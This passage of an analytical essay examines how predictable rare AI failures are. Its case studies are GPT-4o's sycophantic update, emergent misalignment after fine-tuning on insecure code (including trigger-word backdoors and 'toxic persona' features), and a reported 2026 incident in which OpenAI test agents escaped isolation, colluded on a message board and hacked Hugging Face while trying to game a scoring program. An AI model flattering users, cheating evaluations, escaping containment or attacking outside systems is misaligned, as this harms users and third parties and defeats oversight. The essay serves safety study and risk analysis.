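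Every method here also needs a definition of the failure it counts, so the failures it covers are at most grey swans for the developers. An estimate for the fixed sentence about chlorine gas leaves out the same instructions in a different word order, and a forecast for one behaviour gives no information about another. Williams and colleagues partly avoid this limit by having an automated system search the replayed conversations for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. When they applied it retrospectively to GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which OpenAI could have caught before release, but this is only one success and the behaviour was already fairly common.

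Developers also can't use old conversations to predict what people will do with abilities the old model lacked. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release, using live queries. The highest probability of harm found so far would show how close the model had come to failing, perhaps before any failure occurred. If that probability rose gradually, the developer would have time to act, but there would be no warning if an attacker arrived with wording that already worked.

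## Small training changes with large unexpected effects

An update to a language model is a regime break inside the system, while the world stays the same. The company making the update knows exactly when it happens, unlike the hospitals that had to infer a change from their sepsis alerts. It can also put the same questions to the old and new versions before release, but it has to guess which questions to ask. In two cases from early 2025, both involving OpenAI's GPT-4o, a modest change in training altered behaviour that had little obvious connection with the purpose of the change.

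### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful statements. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

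OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin" but compared the longer account of 2 May to a good engineering report on an outage.

OpenAI explains in its longer account that the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

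A small example shows how this can happen. The numbers are invented, because OpenAI's accounts don't give the weights. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

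flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Suppose w starts at 0.25 and two changes each raise it by 0.05. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.71 to 0.69, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.705 to 0.695. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem. Because training repeatedly reinforces the higher-scoring answer, even a small lead can change the model's behaviour a lot.

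### What the tests measured and why OpenAI went ahead

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. None of the tests used in the release decision measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it.

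The user trial was a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. The count would probably rise whether the answers had become better or only more flattering, much as Zillow's accepted offers rose when it overpaid.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Despite their unease, OpenAI released the update because the test results were good and users in the trial liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

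By Sunday 27 April, users' reactions and internal data had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people. Neither account includes an estimate of how many acted on it.

Researchers had published work on sycophancy in language models by 2024, and OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, so the failure was at most a grey swan for the company. OpenAI could have measured the rate of flattery in both versions, so it did not need to forecast a probability. The testers' unease was a real warning but a vague one, and similar doubts presumably come up before releases that turn out fine. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such qualitative signals even when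 the metrics are good.

The damage was limited because OpenAI still had the old version and controlled every copy of the new one. It could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. Flattery had also become more harmful, because more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. OpenAI said this gradual change in use had not been a primary focus.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

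Two months before the flattering update, researchers had reported a stranger effect. The *Nature* version of their paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered, without comment, with code that contained a security flaw. In one example, the user asked for a function that copies a file, and the code also let anyone on the computer alter the copy.

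Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned.

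The researchers had picked those eight questions because they produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Even at that rate, 20 answers would have a 71% chance of including at least one misaligned answer, compared with 99% at the rate for the eight questions. Researchers could therefore find the failure without forecasting rare outputs, as long as they thought to ask a coding model about subjects other than code.

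Betley and colleagues used three control models to look for the cause:

- A model fine-tuned on secure code gave no comparable harmful answers.
- A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but it did not show the same broad malice. The insecure-code model, by contrast, typically still refused openly harmful requests.
- A model fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with users explicitly asking for it, for instance for teaching, did not become broadly misaligned.

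The last control used the same code, so the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the apparent intention behind the answers.

Inspecting the training data would not necessarily have helped. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it write number sequences, and deleted the instruction from the data. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. A model fine-tuned on them also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training data. The researchers could also make the misalignment appear only when a message contained a trigger word, so no number of tests without the word would reveal it.

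### Rates by model

The effect varies widely between models. The table combines figures from Betley and colleagues, Schreiber and Goldstein, and the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper. Some figures come from other teams, so the methods differ slightly.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0% | 20% | 48% |
| Harmful medical advice | 18% | – | 48% |
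| Harmful legal advice | 5% | – | 40% |
| Harmful security advice | 14% | – | 51% |

Fine-tuning on insecure code had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared each one with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 were significantly worse than their secure-code copies in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others were worse in one run. A developer who tried the same training on a small model first to save money would probably have seen nothing wrong.

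### Who expected it?

Before publishing, the team checked for hindsight bias by giving researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones among them, and asking how surprising each would be. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes Owain Evans, who led the project, as saying that researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours that it was "a little survey" and that he knew of no theory that predicted the effect. The survey is modest evidence that the effect was unexpected, but the researchers answered before they knew the results.

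After publication, people on Twitter called the result obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary from the time, argues that most of them were misremembering what they had believed. One referee in the *Peer Review File* seems to have made a similar shift. In the first round, the referee called the observation original and described it as "an unexpected generalisation effect", but in the second round wrote that it was "readily explicable" from earlier findings, especially the discovery that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. On this view, training on insecure code had simply switched off refusal.

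If lost refusals had caused the misalignment, the model trained to comply with harmful requests should have been the most misaligned. It wasn't, and the insecure-code model had mostly kept refusing harmful requests. The lost-refusals explanation is close to Taleb's third condition for a black swan, that people explain the event afterwards in a way that makes it look predictable.

Some people may have seen the effect earlier without predicting it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) mention research in which training models on wrong answers to trivia questions made them toxic, which they say was later called emergent misalignment.

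### The villain explanation

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., June 2025), a paper from OpenAI, offered a better explanation based on the model's internal activity. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. They listed the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most. They then artificially strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it produced misaligned answers.

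Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens its imitation of villains, because villains would write such answers. A model imitating a villain would also answer other questions badly.

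A toy calculation shows why this fits the controls. Suppose the odds that the model writes as a villain rather than a helpful assistant start at 1 to 1,000, and that a villain is ten times as likely to give flawed code to someone who didn't ask for it. If each training example multiplies the odds by ten, they reach 1 to 1 after three examples and 1,000 to 1 after six. If the user asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the odds don't change.

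Real training is messier than this calculation, and the explanation is also incomplete. A careless but kind programmer would write the same flawed code as the villain, so the examples don't favor either character. How malicious the model becomes then depends on how likely it was to write as each character before this training, and the explanation doesn't provide those probabilities.

### Does it predict new cases?

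An explanation that only makes the original result look obvious should fail on cases that were not used to construct it. Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples with good ones in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared only when about 75% of the code examples or 25% of the health examples were bad, but the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. The increased activity could be an early warning, but it could also be a false alarm, since the 5% models passed the behavioural tests.

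Their model trained to cheat on programming tasks provides better evidence. It scored 0% for misalignment on the main test, but its toxic persona feature had become more active, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight. The feature had therefore detected a kind of misbehaviour that the researchers had not used to identify the feature.

The explanation also held in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and raised the misalignment rate to as much as 62% by strengthening a single feature. They searched a million web documents for text that activates the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that a model's internal activity on a question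 before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Other results fit less well. *Position* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of harmful code. Unusual taste in art is not especially characteristic of villains. Part of the misalignment may be a general effect of fine-tuning, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that even secure code makes models somewhat worse. *Position* does not subtract that effect from its rates.

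If models learn their characters from stories, better stories about AI might offer some protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose original training text differed in what it said about AI. All four became misaligned after each of three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. A defender of the villain explanation can reply that the text still contained plenty of human villains. That may be right, but it explains the result after the fact and doesn't count as a successful prediction.

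### Forecasts made before training

The most direct test is to predict a dataset's effect before anyone trains a model on it. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assembles more than 5,000 forecasting problems about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will clearly increase a given failure, such as deception, as measured by multiple-choice questions. The problems cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures.

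Leading language models did about as well as chance when asked directly. On a set where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% right and Claude Fable 5 got 51.0%. Papers on emergent misalignment had been public for over a year, so these models had probably trained on text explaining it, but that apparently wasn't enough for them to predict where the effect would happen next.

Chen and colleagues got better predictions by combining four numbers in a simple formula fitted to past cases. The numbers measure how often the failure occurs in general, how strongly the data push towards it, how prone the model already is to it, and how strong the data's largest push towards any failure is. The formula's predictions depend almost entirely on the last number, which they based on the idea of a broad harmful persona. On new models and datasets, the formula's AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.65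 for the best directly prompted model. The new models were all stronger than those used to fit the formula.

So the villain explanation has some predictive value. The formula's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.134. About 22% of the test cases went wrong, so always forecasting 22% would give an error of about 0.17, which the formula reduces by roughly a fifth. The formula was 69.7% accurate on the evenly split set. If it is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases, only about four in ten of the cases it flags would be harmful at the real rate of 22%.

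The forecasts also cover only failures that someone has named. Chen and colleagues leave unknown failures to future work, though they suggest predicting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment at all. Even a correct forecast of the overall misalignment rate would not be enough to predict how a model will misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and 13 datasets and shows that models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

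### A surprise with little damage

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards, but the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, as far as its authors know, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. Emergent misalignment was outside the expectations of the people surveyed in a way that the flattering update was not outside OpenAI's. It is still not a black swan, because it happened in experiments and had no extreme impact. One *Nature* referee wondered whether the "MechaHitler" incidents involving the chatbot Grok were an example outside the laboratory, but gave no evidence beyond the resemblance.

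Nobody could have estimated the probability of this misbehaviour beforehand without a description of what to look for. The toxic persona feature might have served as a signal, but Wang and colleagues found it by starting from the known misbehaviour. When they used only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona and three related features still ranked among the 100 that had increased most. Someone reading those 100 might have become suspicious, but Wang and colleagues don't know how well the method would work for an unknown failure.

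The effect is easy to reverse once someone has noticed it. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code cut GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Stopping the original training early may also help. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before misalignment became statistically detectable. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful, because in their runs on a 32-billion-parameter model, misalignment and coding skill did not separate cleanly enough for early stopping to work well. A developer would also have to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop, and one who expects only a change in coding style has no reason to do that.

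## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents

The misaligned models in those experiments harmed nobody, but in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and they got out of an environment that it meant to keep separate from the internet. OpenAI let two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. Their main findings were that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

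OpenAI first called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world. California sued in November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". These descriptions are compatible because this particular event was new, but people had already written about the kind of failure behind it.

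### What people had written beforehand

AI systems sometimes earn a reward in a way their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In a 2016 example, an OpenAI program in a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report for an earlier model, describes a closer precedent. During a hacking exercise, a bug had stopped the target from starting, so the model could not complete the task as intended. It explored the test network, found a mistake in the setup and used it to get the answer. OpenAI judged this harmless, but noted that the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. Tasks that looked impossible were also prominent in the July 2026 incident. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a group of 198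 that none of its models had ever solved, although that group made up only 22% of the test.

METR had warned about harm before release, arguing in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that companies' safety frameworks focused too much on the moment of release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* fits that criticism. It set two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Models at either level needed safeguards before release, but only Critical models also needed them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, two months before the break-in, covered internal models "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI had therefore acknowledged the general danger in writing, but its rules for internal models were looser than those for released ones.

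*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion between AI agents as one of the main types of failure and warns that a group can develop abilities or goals that no single member has.

None of these documents described agents in separate tests organising an attack on an outside company. The purpose the agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it. Most agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they had read online that the program would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Someone listing threats might well include an escape from a test, but would be unlikely to think of an attack made for this reason.

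The incident was therefore a grey swan for OpenAI. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) says that AI safety advocates had long worried about an escape of this kind. The incident seems to have been a bigger surprise to Hugging Face, the victim. KQED reported that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, found it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had acted autonomously.

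### Signs from May onwards

The warnings in the table come from OpenAI's account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report.

| Date | Sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing and training continue |
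| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to the message board | On-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents takes down an internal service | Security staff rebuild the service, and evaluations resume |
| 19 July | Another security alert, about a week after the break-in began | OpenAI starts stopping the evaluations and links them to Hugging Face the next day |

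The alert of 27 June is the best evidence that there was a usable signal before the harm. Staff knew about the message board two weeks before the attack and could apparently have stopped the evaluation. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The company concedes in its technical report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

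A slower signal also appeared during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. Agents increasingly probed their test environment and passed messages they were not supposed to send. A change detector might have caught this trend, but OpenAI found it after the incident, using monitors it had improved with what it learned from the attack. It is therefore hard to know whether its June monitors would have shown the trend.

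The attack lasted about two and a half days. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. OpenAI's safeguards did little to limit the damage to Hugging Face.

### What a court means by foreseeable

Courts can treat an event as foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted its details. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car had left a busy road and hit a phone booth, badly injuring the man inside. California's Supreme Court held that the general character of an event has to be foreseeable, but not the precise way it happens. Even an unlikely event can count as foreseeable if a reasonably thoughtful person would have taken it into account. The phone company could not have known which driver would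 hit the booth or when, but the booth stood close to the road, and another car had hit a booth in the same place 20 months earlier. The court therefore left it to a jury to decide whether the company should have foreseen such an accident.

The test therefore concerns the kind of failure, and the result depends on how broadly one describes it. "AI agents escape from a test and damage someone else's computers" was foreseeable by July 2026, given the o1 exercise and the events of May and June. "Hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organise an attack on another company" is harder to call foreseeable, because earlier documents described only parts of it. The broader description seems closer to what the court required in the phone booth case.

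The comparison is only an analogy, because that case was about negligence and California is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state wants a judge to prohibit the practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

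California bases its claim partly on OpenAI's own statements. The company had warned for nearly a decade about cyberattacks using AI, and it told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That total doesn't separate losses of control before July, which would be strong evidence for the state, from later ones, which wouldn't show what OpenAI could have foreseen in July. Relying on past warnings also has the awkward effect that a company that publishes a risk gives future opponents evidence that it knew about it.

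With a count of 80 incidents and a record of how much testing it had done, OpenAI could estimate how often it loses control, with an error of about 25%, assuming the incidents are independent. The chance that an incident causes serious harm outside the company is much harder to estimate because it depends on a few extreme cases.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but if the other labs identified the problem before July, it helps the state argue that the break-in was foreseeable. It is not entirely clear whether they did. Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root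 cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Anthropic and Meta announced only after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

A court also judges foreseeability after the harm has happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those who judged the decision in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that a flood had followed considered the city negligent for not paying, although they had the same information about the risk. Dated evidence such as the alert of 27 June is therefore especially valuable.

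### Designing for some failures

Even if OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure, it could not have guaranteed that no agent would ever misbehave. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes that developers make a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. A company running very many copies of a model cannot rule out rare failures, so the paper suggests showing that the system as a whole can survive some of them.

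Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each of which fails with a probability of 0.001, and other safeguards can contain up to ten failures. On average, one copy fails. If failures are independent, the chance that exactly k copies fail is close to

e^(−1)/k!,

and adding this up for every k from 11 upwards gives about 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared cause, such as a flaw in training, that makes most copies fail together. If c is the probability of the shared cause,

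total risk ≈ c + (chance of more than ten independent failures),

or 1/10,000 + 1/100,000,000. The risk is now about 10,000 times greater, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Better individual copies would hardly help. Cutting each copy's own failure rate to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the second term to about 2 in 10^19, but the total would remain 1 in 10,000. This is the common-cause failure that made Waymo's cars need help at the same time.

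If agents can communicate, one failure can also cause others. Suppose there is no shared cause, but every two failures lead to one more on average, and the new failures can cause others at the same rate. The average number of failures only doubles, from one to two. But if the numbers vary randomly around these averages, the chance of more than ten failures rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 50.

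Shared training and a message board both seem to have linked the agents' failures in July. If agents had failed independently at a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have taken about 700,000 of them to produce 700 failures. The figure of 1,200 counts only agents that used the message board, so 700 out of 1,200 is not the failure rate for all the agents in the test. A single unreleased model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%, so most of the agents had the same training and the same tendency to persist. Agents also drew others in through the message board. More than 50 had posted on it within a few hours of the first message, and hundreds joined the attack within hours of one agent finding a way in.

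OpenAI changed its rules after the incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and would review a model before staff use it and again before release. It can also now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

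A fast halt limits how many other agents a failing one can recruit, but speed was not the main problem in June, when staff looked at the message board and let the evaluation continue. A written safety case might have helped more with that decision. It would presumably have assumed that agents could not reach the internet or each other. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, the internal team saw both assumptions fail, so the safety case would no longer have held and somebody would have had to justify continuing.

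A safety case offers less protection against a shared cause of failure that its writers haven't thought of. Testing finds such causes slowly, because many agents in one evaluation share its conditions, just as Waymo's cars shared a power grid. By the rule of three, a company would need 30,000 independent evaluations without a mass failure to be 95% confident that such failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 evaluations.

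### What forecasting records measure

A company that can't estimate a risk from its own tests might turn to people with good forecasting records, but those people have recently done poorly on AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with exceptional results in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

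Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Averaging many forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, but most of these pointed the same way. A similar error matters for safety, because people who underestimate how well agents can hack will also overestimate how well a test environment can contain them. Still, people already track revenue and benchmark scores, so forecasts of them are weak evidence about whether anyone can anticipate a failure that nobody has written a forecasting question about.

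Even a perfect record on yes-or-no questions can be a poor guide to extreme losses. Taleb and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters, argued this in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). Yes-or-no forecasts are scored only as right or wrong, however large the loss from the event. When losses are fat-tailed, most of the expected loss may come from the few largest cases, which count no more than small ones in a forecaster's score.

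Suppose three forecasters each give a 5% chance that an AI break-in will cost some company more than $10 million next year. They will get identical scores whatever happens. But they may disagree about the tail. If the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), the average loss among those above a threshold K is

K × α/(α − 1).

A forecaster who believes α is 3 expects an average loss of $15 million if the loss passes $10 million. With an α of 1.5 the average is $30 million, and with 1.1 it is $110 million. At 1 or below, there is no finite average. The three forecasts look the same in a tournament, but how much protection a company should buy depends heavily on which α is right.

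Scores can also reward people for ignoring rare disasters. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If one of 100 possible disasters happens, a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance scores 0.0099, and one who called them all impossible scores 0.0100. Ordinary luck on other questions would hide such a small difference. A logarithmic score would separate the two forecasters because its penalty is unlimited when an event that someone called impossible happens, but neither score depends on the size of the loss.

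A forecasting question about whether AI agents would break into an outside company during 2026 would have resolved "yes" in July. It would also have resolved "yes" if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion and the agents had continued for months.

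## The argument that black swans are inevitable

Because forecasters and tests both have blind spots, some researchers conclude that catastrophic surprises will happen however well people prepare. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) states that "Black Swan events are inevitable" and that AI systems therefore need to be unusually robust. It cites a source for the claim of inevitability but doesn't argue for it. Later papers tried to give a mathematical argument, but the idea is older than modern AI.

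### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. None of these problems would have been serious alone.

Perrow argued that if a system is both complex and tightly coupled, some combination of small failures will eventually cause a large one. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows so quickly from the last that nobody can interrupt a failure before it spreads. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, not because they are common. He thought extra safety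 devices could make matters worse by adding more parts that interact, and he concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

The investment funds of August 2007 had both properties. No fund could see what the others held, and one fund's selling caused losses at the rest within hours. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example, the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and wiped about a trillion dollars off share values in minutes.

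Other researchers have studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that run complex, dangerous systems with few disasters. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that future AI systems may need similar operators, and detectors that warn these operators of unusual events without raising so many false alarms that people stop paying attention. The good records of these organisations don't refute Perrow, because decades of safe operation are compatible with a small chance of disaster. But he gave no figure for that chance, which makes his claim hard to test.

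### Disasters that look impossible

Perrow located the problem in the system, but *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a decision-maker's misperception alone can cause a black swan, even in a stationary (unchanging) environment.

One of their examples is Victor Prather, who rode a balloon to 113,720 feet in May 1961 to test a pressure suit. The test succeeded, but after coming down in the sea, Prather opened his faceplate for fresh air, slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line, and drowned when the suit filled. The planners had underestimated the danger of an open faceplate, though nothing about the sea or the suit had changed.

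Their main example, the 2008 bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, fits less well. They write that the bank failed within 72 hours without any precursor, and that only investors' perception of it changed in that time. But Bear Stearns, a similar bank, had needed a rescue six months earlier. Investors also stop lending to a bank when they lose confidence in it, so their perception was part of the bank's environment.

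Lee and colleagues describe the world as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state, and a reward R for each action in each state. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its value V(π) is the average total reward it earns over T steps.

The decision-maker perceives this process with two distortions from prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people judge risks. The first is a function, u, that replaces each reward with a perceived reward and exaggerates small losses but can shrink enormous ones. For example, in the formula that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992, a loss of x dollars feels like 2.25 × x^0.88, so losing $100 feels like losing $129, but losing $1 million feels like losing $429,000. The second function, w, replaces each probability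 with a perceived one. For losses, it shrinks small probabilities and may turn the smallest into zero.

A state and action form a stationary black swan if

u(R) − R > C and 0 < P < ε, but w(P) = 0,

where R is a loss, C is a large constant and ε is a small one. In other words, the event is possible but looks impossible, and the decision-maker underrates the loss by more than C. (In the full definition, w applies to cumulative probabilities, which makes no difference for the rarest event.)

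Suppose a delivery company must choose a route for its drones. On the long route, every parcel arrives late and earns $8. On the short route, one drone in 200 crashes and costs $1,000, and the other parcels arrive on time and earn $10 each. The company thinks a crash would cost $400 and treats any chance below 1% as zero.

| What the company believes | Value of the long route | Value of the short route |
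|---|---|---|
| The truth | $8.00 | $4.95 |
| A crash costs $400, with the correct probability | $8.00 | $7.95 |
| A crash is impossible | $8.00 | $10.00 |

The company chooses the short route and earns an average of $3.05 less per flight than it could have. Treating a crash as impossible is enough to cause this mistake, even if the company knows exactly what a crash would cost, while underrating the cost would not have caused it alone. Yet the definition requires both errors. It therefore excludes a flood that a town thinks is impossible if the town knows exactly how much damage a flood would do, though Taleb would call that flood a black swan.

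It is also doubtful that people generally give rare losses too little weight. In Lee and colleagues' own example of prospect theory, most people would pay $15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of only $10, so they give the rare loss too much weight. Someone whose w shrank a 1% chance would refuse the insurance. The paper's appendix mentions both kinds of error. Workers who have never seen an accident may underestimate the danger of their job, while news coverage leads people to overestimate the danger of plane crashes.

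A learned system can make the mistake without any human psychology. The drone company has a 37% chance of completing its first 200 short flights without a crash. If it does, a model trained on that record would estimate a crash rate of zero. Lee and colleagues treat this as an error of estimation, which more data will correct. An error of perception would remain even with more data. If the company's software records every crash as a cancelled order, 10,000 more flights will make the estimated crash rate more precise without correcting it.

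They argue that standard ways of handling risk are not much help here. Planning for the worst case leads to excessive caution, such as never putting money in a bank because any bank might fail. They also argue that penalising policies whose rewards vary a lot doesn't work, because black swans are too rare to affect the variance much. In the drone example, however, crashes raise the standard deviation of earnings on the short route from zero to about $71. The method still fails for a company with no recorded crashes, because it would calculate a standard deviation of zero and the penalty would not discourage it from using the short route.

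### What the theorems assume

Lee and colleagues begin with cases where misperception does no harm. Theorem 1 covers decisions with a single step (T = 1). The function u never reverses the order of two rewards, so if

R(s, a) ≥ R(s, b), then u(R(s, a)) ≥ u(R(s, b)),
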